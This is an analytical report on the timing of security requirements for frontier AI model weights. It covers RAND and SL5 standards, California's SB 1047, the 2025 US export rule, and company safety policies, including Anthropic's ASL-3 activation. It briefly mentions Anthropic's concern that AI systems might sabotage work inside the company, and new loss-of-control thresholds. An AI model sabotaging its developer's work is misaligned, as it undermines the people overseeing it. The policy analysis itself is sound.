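That first version covers only measures that take years to arrange. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to the security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already use. The draft describes an isolated network containing smaller "weight enclaves" where only approved code can run. It deals mainly with outside attackers and human insiders, and leaves measures specific to misbehaving models to later versions. Each company decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, so the draft, like RAND's study, does not include a trigger.

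In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the same goal. Nevo also warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, even the lower levels will need stronger measures over time, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop.

Government bodies have also begun to work on the subject. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) listed talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for data centre security from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST then released a draft publication on securing data centres used to train and run AI. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic measures.

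### Why a test cannot start a five-year upgrade

How long a security upgrade takes determines which triggers are useful. Let U be the time the upgrade takes and L the lead time from the trigger to the model crossing the dangerous threshold, both in months. Suppose work starts when the trigger fires and training continues. If U is larger than L, a dangerous model's weights are under-protected for U − L months. Otherwise, the upgrade finishes in time.

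If the trigger fires after the model has crossed the threshold, L is negative. In the Heron example from the first section, L was −22 days for the checkpoint test, so the table there shows 90 + 22 = 112 days of exposure.

The table applies the formula to three upgrades. Six months is the task force's target for activating SL5 once all preparation is complete. Twelve months is RAND's rough figure for most of its urgent measures, and sixty months is its example for the most advanced measures.

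| Length of upgrade | Test finds the ability 1 month late | Test gives 3 months' warning | Forecast gives 12 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months exposed | 3 months exposed | None |
| 12 months | 13 months exposed | 9 months exposed | None |
| 60 months | 61 months exposed | 57 months exposed | 48 months exposed |

In the 100-day run described earlier, a sixfold safety buffer could give at most about three months of warning. If the dangerous level lies at the end of that run, at 10 times the old model's effective compute, the warning comes at about 1.7 times (10 ÷ 6). The run reaches that point on day 17, which leaves 83 days.

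A larger buffer would give more warning, but the buffer required soon becomes impractically large. Suppose the effective compute of a developer's best model grows steadily at tenfold per year. To give U months of warning, a test has to detect danger while the model's effective compute is still below the threshold by a factor of 10 to the power of U/12. That factor is about 3 for a six-month upgrade, 10 for a one-year upgrade and 100,000 for a five-year upgrade. A model with a hundred-thousandth of the dangerous level of effective compute would be several generations behind, and there is little reason to expect it to show any trace of the ability. SaferAI had already doubted that even a fourfold buffer would give warning of every ability.

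The developer could instead stop training when the warning comes. If the model has not yet crossed the threshold, this replaces the period of exposure with a delay of the same length. A three-month pause might be tolerable, but a 57-month pause would amount to abandoning the model, and a developer that paused alone would also fall behind its competitors. Once the model has crossed the threshold, as Heron had, a pause doesn't shorten the exposure.

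A multi-year upgrade therefore has to be triggered before the model itself can be tested, for example by a fixed date, a decision to build a new data centre, or a broad forecast of where the field is heading. The task force's plan separates preparation from activation, so once the buildings, chips and vetted staff are in place, only the six months of activation count towards U. With three months' warning, the weights would still be exposed for three months, so even a prepared company would need a forecast or a short pause. The six-month figure is also a target set before anyone had built the system.

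### What the protection costs in money and research time

RAND specified headcounts and data limits for its levels, but it did not estimate what any level would cost or how much it would slow research. Mitch and colleagues rate the burden of their four approaches only in words such as "high" and "low". Still, the engineering requirements show where the costs would arise.

Researchers would lose familiar tools at SL3 because, RAND noted, many existing methods give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings. Security staff also have to review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND thought could cause significant delays. At SL4, popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so much outside code, and the developer would have to secure them or write its own.

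In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues go further and ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves, so researchers could not immediately see the result of changing code that touches the weights. Every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before running there. To limit the damage to research, the draft allows quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

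Training across several sites might become impossible. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for its limited connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. Current distributed training methods exchange large amounts of data far too often for physical delivery. The draft speculates that reinforcement learning might work with one physical exchange per day, and it lists training across sites among its main open questions.

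Nobody has published a measurement of how much these security levels slow work, so the percentages below are hypothetical. In Heron's case, a rule that applies before the run keeps staff under strict controls for 184 days longer than a rule that waits for the checkpoint test. If the controls slowed work by 10%, the earlier rule would set progress back about 18 days. If they slowed it by 30%, the setback would be about 55 days. Whether an early trigger is a minor nuisance or a serious handicap therefore depends largely on the size of the slowdown. The closest available substitute for a measurement is OpenAI's experience in 2026, which a later section covers.

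Staffing would be slow and intrusive. RAND wanted background checks for all employees at SL3, with extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At SL5, the task force would require two authorised people in the secure areas at all times. It doubts whether private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a determined state's agents, and thinks they may need government help or new legal powers.

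The chips are a further obstacle. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but it was not ready for production use on AI chips in mid-2024. Almost two years later, the task force found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the main processor for part of their protection, and that the manufacturers' security assumptions still left out physical attacks. An AI developer cannot fix these gaps by spending more in the month when a test comes back positive.

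### Building security in before the final run

Security work is also less disruptive before a large training run begins, when a developer can change the layout of a building, the choice of chips or the design of its software without interrupting anything. Once the run has started, the same change may require moving the weights, rewriting tools that hundreds of people use, or stopping the run.

Thiergart and colleagues apply this argument to buildings and chips. Shielding against leaked signals has to be built in during construction as far as practicable. Chip makers need years to develop security features, so an AI developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues write in their draft that these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent".

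An interrupted run also wastes computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that this cost complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from a breach. If a run uses 100,000 chips, each worth $2 per hour, every idle day costs $4.8 million and a 90-day wait for better security costs $432 million. If staff found the same weakness three months before the run, they could fix it while the chips did other work. The developer could also reduce the loss by giving the chips other work during a pause, if that work did not need the missing protection.

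Early work can also be wasted. The dangerous ability may arrive later than expected or in a different kind of model, and the expensive installation may be out of date by then. A company that builds to version 0.1 of the SL5 draft may have to rebuild, because the draft says that significant revision is expected. The draft also requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks, although no reliable way to do so exists.

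RAND generally advised companies to get the measures for one level working well before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. It made an exception for companies that have to climb several levels within a few years, advising them to identify the slowest measures and start them alongside the basic ones. Shielded buildings and custom chips are expensive and take years, but they hardly slow research before they are in use. Bans on interactive coding and tight limits on access slow research from the first day, but a company that has already built the necessary tools can impose them fairly quickly. A developer could therefore start on the buildings and chips while the forecast danger is still distant, and wait for a trigger closer to the danger before restricting its researchers.

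## 2024 and early 2025: legal duties tied to the start of a training run

RAND did not say who should decide that a model needs strong protection, or when. In 2024, California's legislators proposed an answer in Senate Bill 1047, written mainly by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required any developer planning a large enough training run to secure the model before the run began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In January 2025, the US government issued an export rule that also used training compute to determine which models it covered, and set security conditions for storing their weights. A new administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying.

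### Which models SB 1047 covered

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated this cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model also came under the bill if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

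From 2027, a state agency was to revise the operation counts every year. It could not change the dollar limits, which rose only with inflation, so the bill would have covered fewer runs of a given size as computing prices fell. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered it. If chips later do twice as much work for the same rent, the same run costs $69 million and the bill would no longer have applied.

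### Duties before training and duties before use

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification after training;
- be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control;
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for it, and publish a redacted copy;
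- take reasonable care over any other measures needed to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage.

The shutdown duty was a form of containment, while the duty to prevent unauthorised access addressed theft. Protection had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine cyberattacks, physical intrusion and deception. The definition did not specify a budget or team size, so it could cover attackers ranging from RAND's SL3, such as a well-funded criminal syndicate, to states carrying out their top-priority operations.

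Compute therefore determined whether the duty applied, but the level of protection required depended on the model's risks, which the developer would have had to forecast because the model did not exist yet. The bill required an annual review of protections and capabilities, but a training run could begin and end between two reviews. Heron's pretraining, for example, lasts four months.

The developer had more duties to meet before using the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, or making it available to the public. It had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not use or release the model. Heron must have security in place by 1 March 2027, when pretraining starts. Its assessment is due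 by 1 October 2027, when staff begin using the model, four months before release.

If someone stole the weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the developer had 72 hours after learning of it to tell the state's attorney general. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the smallest covered run, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Even if weak security had not yet caused such harm or danger, the attorney general could ask a court to order improvements.

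### The case for compute

Before a run there is no model to test, but the developer can estimate how many operations the run will take. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the bill's limit. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

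An operation count is also harder to get wrong than a capability test because it does not depend on elicitation. Weak elicitation, which Anthropic had found in some of its own tests, can hide a model's abilities.

Outsiders can also check compute. SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The smallest cluster covered had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which it would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cloud company can notice a customer renting that much capacity without learning anything about the model's abilities.

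President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had set a federal precedent with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It required companies to tell the government about current and planned training of models above that threshold, including how they protected the training process and the weights. The order did not require any particular level of protection, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

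Compute is only a stand-in for danger, and a later section covers the evidence that it has become a poor guide. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by requiring the state agency, in its yearly revisions, to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Evidence about the abilities of existing models would then have set the limit for future ones. However, the agency could have made this correction only after someone had identified a dangerous model below the limit, and the first revision was not due until January 2027.

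The bill made no separate provision for runs that grew beyond their original plan. If a developer planned for 8 × 10^25 operations and then kept training past 10^26, the time for meeting the duties had already passed. A cautious developer would therefore have had to treat any run that might come close to the limit as covered.

### Objections, replies and amendments

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), argued that it would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. The burden of security would have depended heavily on the size of the company. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen security staff. At $400,000 each, a team of 24 would cost $9.6 million a year, nearly a tenth of the computing bill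 for the smallest covered run. That sum would be negligible for a developer that spends billions, though strict controls might noticeably affect its research.

Wiener replied that the bill was a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This was a fair description of the testing and the written protocol, but the bill went further than the companies had on the timing of weight security. Anthropic had promised stronger protection once warning tests came back positive, whereas SB 1047 required protection against sophisticated attackers before any covered run, even if no earlier model had set off a warning. Wiener defended acting early on principle. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying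 that society has "a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen". AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

The word "reasonable" left developers unsure how much protection they needed. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with others that made similarly powerful models. That comparison would do little to raise standards if every leading developer had weak security. Outside audits were to begin in 2026, and the state was to issue more specific guidance by January 2027, so the requirement would have been vaguest in the first year or two.

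Nobody could yet build SL5, so a stricter duty to stop every advanced persistent threat would have amounted to a ban on large training runs. The word "reasonable" avoided that, but it did not ensure that the weights would be safe from the attackers the bill named.

In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to meet some of the criticism:

- They changed the legal standard for developers' safety duties from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".
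- They limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat.
- They dropped a planned new state agency and gave oversight to a nine-member board within an existing one.
- They added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, to protect start-ups that build on other companies' open models.

The last change and the $100 million limit together put small developers largely outside the bill. Compliance was harder for developers that publish their weights, and much of the conflict came from the rules on what happens after release rather than the requirement to secure weights during training. These developers could meet the duty to prevent unauthorised access, because it covered only copies under their own control and publication is an authorised release. Securing such a model during training also makes sense, since the developer may decide after testing not to publish it. But the general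 duties of care extended to copies in other people's hands, which a developer cannot monitor or recall.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the choice of trigger. He described the debate as being over whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

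The point about small models is a real weakness of any compute threshold, though it could equally support adding a second trigger for them. The other criticism doesn't fit weight theft well, because the environment, the decisions and the data all depend on how a model is used, which is mostly unknown when training starts and which a thief can change. A stolen customer service model that happens to be good at cyberattacks is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

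Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he said any such law had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In his veto message, he did not discuss the cybersecurity duty or its timing, or explain how a developer could measure the actual risks of a model it had not yet trained. Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. A year later, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53.

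### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This export rule dealt mainly with AI chips, but it also created a control on the weights of advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. BIS cited the risk that such models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

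The control started at 10^26 training operations, but this limit could rise. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a closed model was exempt if it had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the limit for closed models would rise to that number, on the reasoning that there is little point in guarding abilities anyone can download. But benchmarks measure general ability, so an exempt model could still be much better than any published one at a particular dangerous skill. SB 1047 had no such adjustment to its limit.

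Training compute determined which weights the rule covered, but the duty began when someone sent them abroad or moved them between parties in a foreign country. Certain disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States also counted as exports, except those to permanent employees of companies based in the US or 18 other listed places, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. A US developer that trained a model at home and kept the weights there could therefore comply without improving its security. The rule also applied to foreign developers, because it covered weights produced abroad with US-controlled chips.

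Exporting covered weights to any destination generally required a licence. Companies based in the listed places could receive the weights without one if they stored them in a facility that met the rule's security conditions and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies based anywhere else. Operators of foreign data centres could apply for a standing authorisation to receive US chips. Those that obtained it had to meet the same security conditions and needed separate permission to train a covered model outside the listed places.

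The conditions were much more specific than SB 1047's "reasonable" protection:

- The data centre had to meet the US government's security requirements for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The weights had to stay on devices that no other organisation used.
- Every interface to the weights needed a limit on how much data could leave.
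- Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning.
- The operator had to vet staff and run a programme to detect insider threats.

Copying one terabyte of weights in six months requires a speed of about 63 kilobytes per second. An interface running just below that speed could release almost two full copies a year without meeting the narrow-functions condition. RAND's suggested limit at SL4 was 5% of the weights per year across all connections, so the threshold for that condition was about 40 times higher. The rule still required the operator to limit each interface to the rate its legitimate work needed, which could be far lower.

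Even where the conditions applied during training, they may not have covered the whole run, because the control applied only to weights trained with at least 10^26 operations. A steady 100-day run of 4 × 10^26 operations reaches that threshold on day 25, so on a literal reading the control would not have covered earlier checkpoints. SB 1047 would have required protection before training began.

### How the government withdrew it

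Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The announcement did not mention model weights or the conditions for storing them, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of whether officials thought those conditions were sound.

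The rule stayed legally in effect for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in effect in May 2026, even though nobody enforced it. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS published a new rule on 19 November 2026 that covers remote access to advanced chips and formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights.

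## 2025 to February 2026: company policies revised and first applied

California never enacted SB 1047 and the US government never enforced the export rule, so neither compelled a developer to secure its weights. But in May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Security Standard in its own policy for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy because it doubted that one company could meet the strongest levels of protection alone.

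### When protection starts under six policies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that by December 2025, eleven of the twelve companies with published safety policies had promised to protect their weights, and eight had named conditions for halting development. The table compares six of these policies, including Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Meta's entry describes its original framework, which the company has since replaced.

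| Policy | When weight security begins | Operative words | Protection required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | When tests cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold | "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" | ASL-3, against most attackers but not states that target the company |
| OpenAI, "High" models (April 2025) | During development | "appropriate security controls as they are developed" | A list of security practices |
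| OpenAI, "Critical" models (April 2025) | During development, once a model reaches the level or OpenAI forecasts that it will | "safeguards even during the development" | Not yet specified, so development halts until it is |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Before further development of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level | "acceptable level of risk for further development or deployment" | SL2 for misuse risks, SL3 or SL4 for automated AI research |
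| Microsoft (February 2025) | When a model qualifies for an early screening | "subject to robust baseline security protection" | A baseline, then more for High and Critical models |
| Meta, original framework | When Meta rates a model's risk as high or critical | "Access is limited to a core research team" (high) | Limited access and protection against hacking |
| Amazon | When tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | "Appropriate" safeguards |

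OpenAI's policy requires a High model to be secured against theft during development, but does not require safeguards against misuse until later. A Critical model needs both during development, as well as safeguards against the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and had not written a security standard for them. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had written one.

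The promise for High models depends on OpenAI learning early enough that a model is High. Its standard tests take place before deployment, when development may be nearly over. To allow for this, OpenAI will test an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, and it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Even so, a model that unexpectedly turns out to be High could spend most of its development under ordinary protection.

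Microsoft applies security requirements earlier. It first screens models for leading indicators (early signs of the abilities it worries about), then runs a deeper assessment that rates the risk from low to critical. Any model that triggers the screening must have baseline security, whatever the result. A High rating also requires encrypted weights and protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. This gives some protection before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, though how much depends on how strong the "robust" baseline is.

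Google DeepMind makes security a condition of further development, but requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. It can accept a lower level of security if it judges that level adequate, for example because other developers apply the same level to similar models. Meta's original framework was closest to a release-time trigger in its treatment of moderate-risk models, whose security would "depend on the release strategy". For critical-risk models, Meta promised protection only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable.

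In the Heron example, OpenAI's rule for Critical models would apply from 1 May 2027, when staff forecast the dangerous ability. Amazon's would apply from 1 September, when a test demonstrates it. Anthropic's would probably apply from a date in between, because a test in July might neither find the ability nor rule it out.

Three of the companies revised their policies in 2026:

- Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation.
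- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), adds loss of control to the chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks that the original framework covered.
- In version 3.1, also published in April, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for misuse risks from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

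Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google DeepMind now also uses "tracked capability levels", set below the critical ones, to track and assess some risks earlier. The company recommends security levels for the critical capability levels but not for the tracked ones.

Triggering security requirements earlier helps little if the required protection would not stop the likely thief. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the companies' safety practices, called the 2025 plans far too weak for the models they were meant to cover. It wrote that OpenAI's controls for High models sounded like SL2 or slightly better, and objected that OpenAI had not said which attackers the controls should stop. It also found no details that made Google DeepMind's plans credible.

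### If a model outran its protection

Anthropic's policy had the most detailed procedure for a model that needed protection the company did not yet have. Version 2.0 introduced this procedure in October 2024. That version also redefined safety levels to describe sets of safeguards instead of models, so a model could need stronger security without needing stronger safeguards against misuse. For example, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would need ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse.

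Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The upper threshold called for at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states but which Anthropic had not yet specified. A model would reach this threshold by causing, or being projected to cause, two years' worth of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold per year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

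Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, kept the October 2024 sequence and specified who made the decisions:

1. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold rise in effective compute until ASL-3 protection was ready.
2. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim measure, such as an isolated network. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.
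3. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to delete the weights.
4. In the meantime, staff had to pause any model in pretraining once it had as much effective compute as the one that needed the protection. Training could resume when ASL-3 security was in place and they had established that it was sufficient for the new model.

Security alone was enough for training to resume, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers were not ready.

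Suppose Anthropic finds that one model needs ASL-3 security, which will take 90 days to install. On the same day, it starts to pretrain another model, whose effective compute grows at a constant rate and will reach four times the first model's after 80 days. The new model matches the first model's effective compute on day 20, so training stops for 70 days, until the security is ready on day 90. If the security work had begun 70 days earlier, it would have finished on day 20 and training would not have stopped. The rule therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason to prepare in advance.

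As Anthropic pointed out, deletion was unlikely because the weights could normally be moved to a small isolated network. Even this interim measure would interrupt most research on the model. The comparison with new models had a more serious weakness. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but models increasingly gain abilities in reinforcement learning and other later training. A new model could therefore stay below the limit throughout pretraining and overtake the older one afterwards.

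Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and thereby created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk itself. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

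Anthropic prepared for ASL-3 well before it had a model that might need it. In October 2024 it published a list of planned security controls, many of them already in place. Its next major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for biological and other weapons to stay under ASL-2. However, it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and expected to need practice to get them right.

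That model was Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to the threshold, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

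None of this showed that Claude Opus 4 could give a novice significant help with a weapon. Anthropic said it had not decided whether the model needed ASL-3 and might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary. It applied ASL-3 anyway because it could no longer rule out the need, and because such questions take longer to settle as models get closer to a threshold. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, which is stricter.

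Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on the developer for this reason. If Anthropic had waited for a firm finding, it would have either delayed the launch or released the model and stored its weights under protection that might have been too weak. Controls applied early may turn out to be unnecessary, but Anthropic could remove them later, whereas it could not undo a theft.

The new security programme added more than 100 controls. To access the weights, an employee had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired automatically. Company computers would run only approved software, and changes to important code needed extra review. About 5.2% of staff worked in security or related roles, just above the lower end of the 5 to 10% that Anthropic had expected the standard to require.

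The limits on outgoing data, which RAND had recommended as a defence against copying the weights, were still "preliminary". Anthropic expected them to become tight enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. It also planned to reduce exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them. An outside audit had examined the programme's initial design and suggested improvements, but Anthropic published no independent measurement of how well the finished programme would resist an attack.

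Anthropic wrote that it was activating ASL-3 "as part of launching Claude Opus 4". Launch is the right time to start filtering customers' conversations, but the weights had existed throughout training. The first use of a policy with a training-time trigger therefore formally coincided with a release. Actual protection probably began earlier, because Anthropic already had many of the controls and had decided after the previous launch to build the rest. However, its report does not give the date each control began to cover the model's checkpoints, so outsiders cannot tell how long the weights had weaker protection.

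About seven months passed between the published plan and the activation, and work on the upgrade had begun before the plan. Claude Opus 4 came out only about three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If Anthropic had waited for worrying results from one model before starting work, it might well not have finished in time for the next. This supports starting preparations based on a forecast, even for a security standard well below the one needed to stop state attackers.

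### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

Version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined sophistication by access rather than skill, so the term covered anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covered other employees, who have the least opportunity to steal anything.

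AI Lab Watch called this exception dubious. It probably covers many people, and outsiders who hack their accounts may gain the same access. The newsletter wrote that Anthropic had added the exception "at the last minute", presumably because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version.

Anthropic gave a different reason in the policy's change log. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely shared way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Because only a few employees could steal the model, it thought they did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it was mainly concerned that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

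The timing fits AI Lab Watch's suspicion but does not prove it, because a company might also review a standard closely just before having to apply it. Requiring a second person's approval partly addresses the concern about hacked accounts, since one account is no longer enough to access the weights. Anthropic's argument from the small number of employees is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights for anyone to use. Each additional person with access makes it more likely that at least one insider is willing and able to do this.

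The change also left ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates. Comparisons of triggers need to account for such changes, because a company can weaken its promise by excluding attackers it previously covered, without changing when protection starts.

### Version 3.0: plans for the company, recommendations for the industry

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions described the safeguards at each level as requirements Anthropic would meet before training or deploying a sufficiently dangerous model. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do from a more ambitious list of the protections needed at each level of model ability. Anthropic believes the protections on this list would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them.

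The division mainly affects security at the highest levels. Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic explained the change by arguing that the strongest protections in the old policy might be impossible without collective action, citing RAND's SL5 as an example. It said it had been able to implement the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost.

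Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty also weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.
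- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth.
- A single company would find the requirements at the higher levels very hard to meet.

The same ambiguity affected automated AI research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated research. But it said that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

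These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Ambiguous tests are a reason to protect weights earlier, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or to base the requirement on something easier to measure, but not to drop it. The practical argument is stronger. But while RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, it did not say the same of SL4, so a refusal to promise SL4 would have to rest on cost and competition.

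Anthropic decided against defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, which it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy. It instead introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of nonbinding goals, and promised to grade its progress on them publicly. One of the first goals was to start ambitious research projects on "unprecedented levels of information security". The company also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports would describe any gap between its own protection and its recommendations for the industry.

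Three small revisions followed within about three months:

- Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) stated more clearly that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The company also reported that it had started the planned security research projects.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
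- Version 3.3 (26 May) changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause pretraining in circumstances it had defined in advance. A policy that merely allows a pause leaves the decision to executives at a time when the commercial pressure to continue may be greatest.

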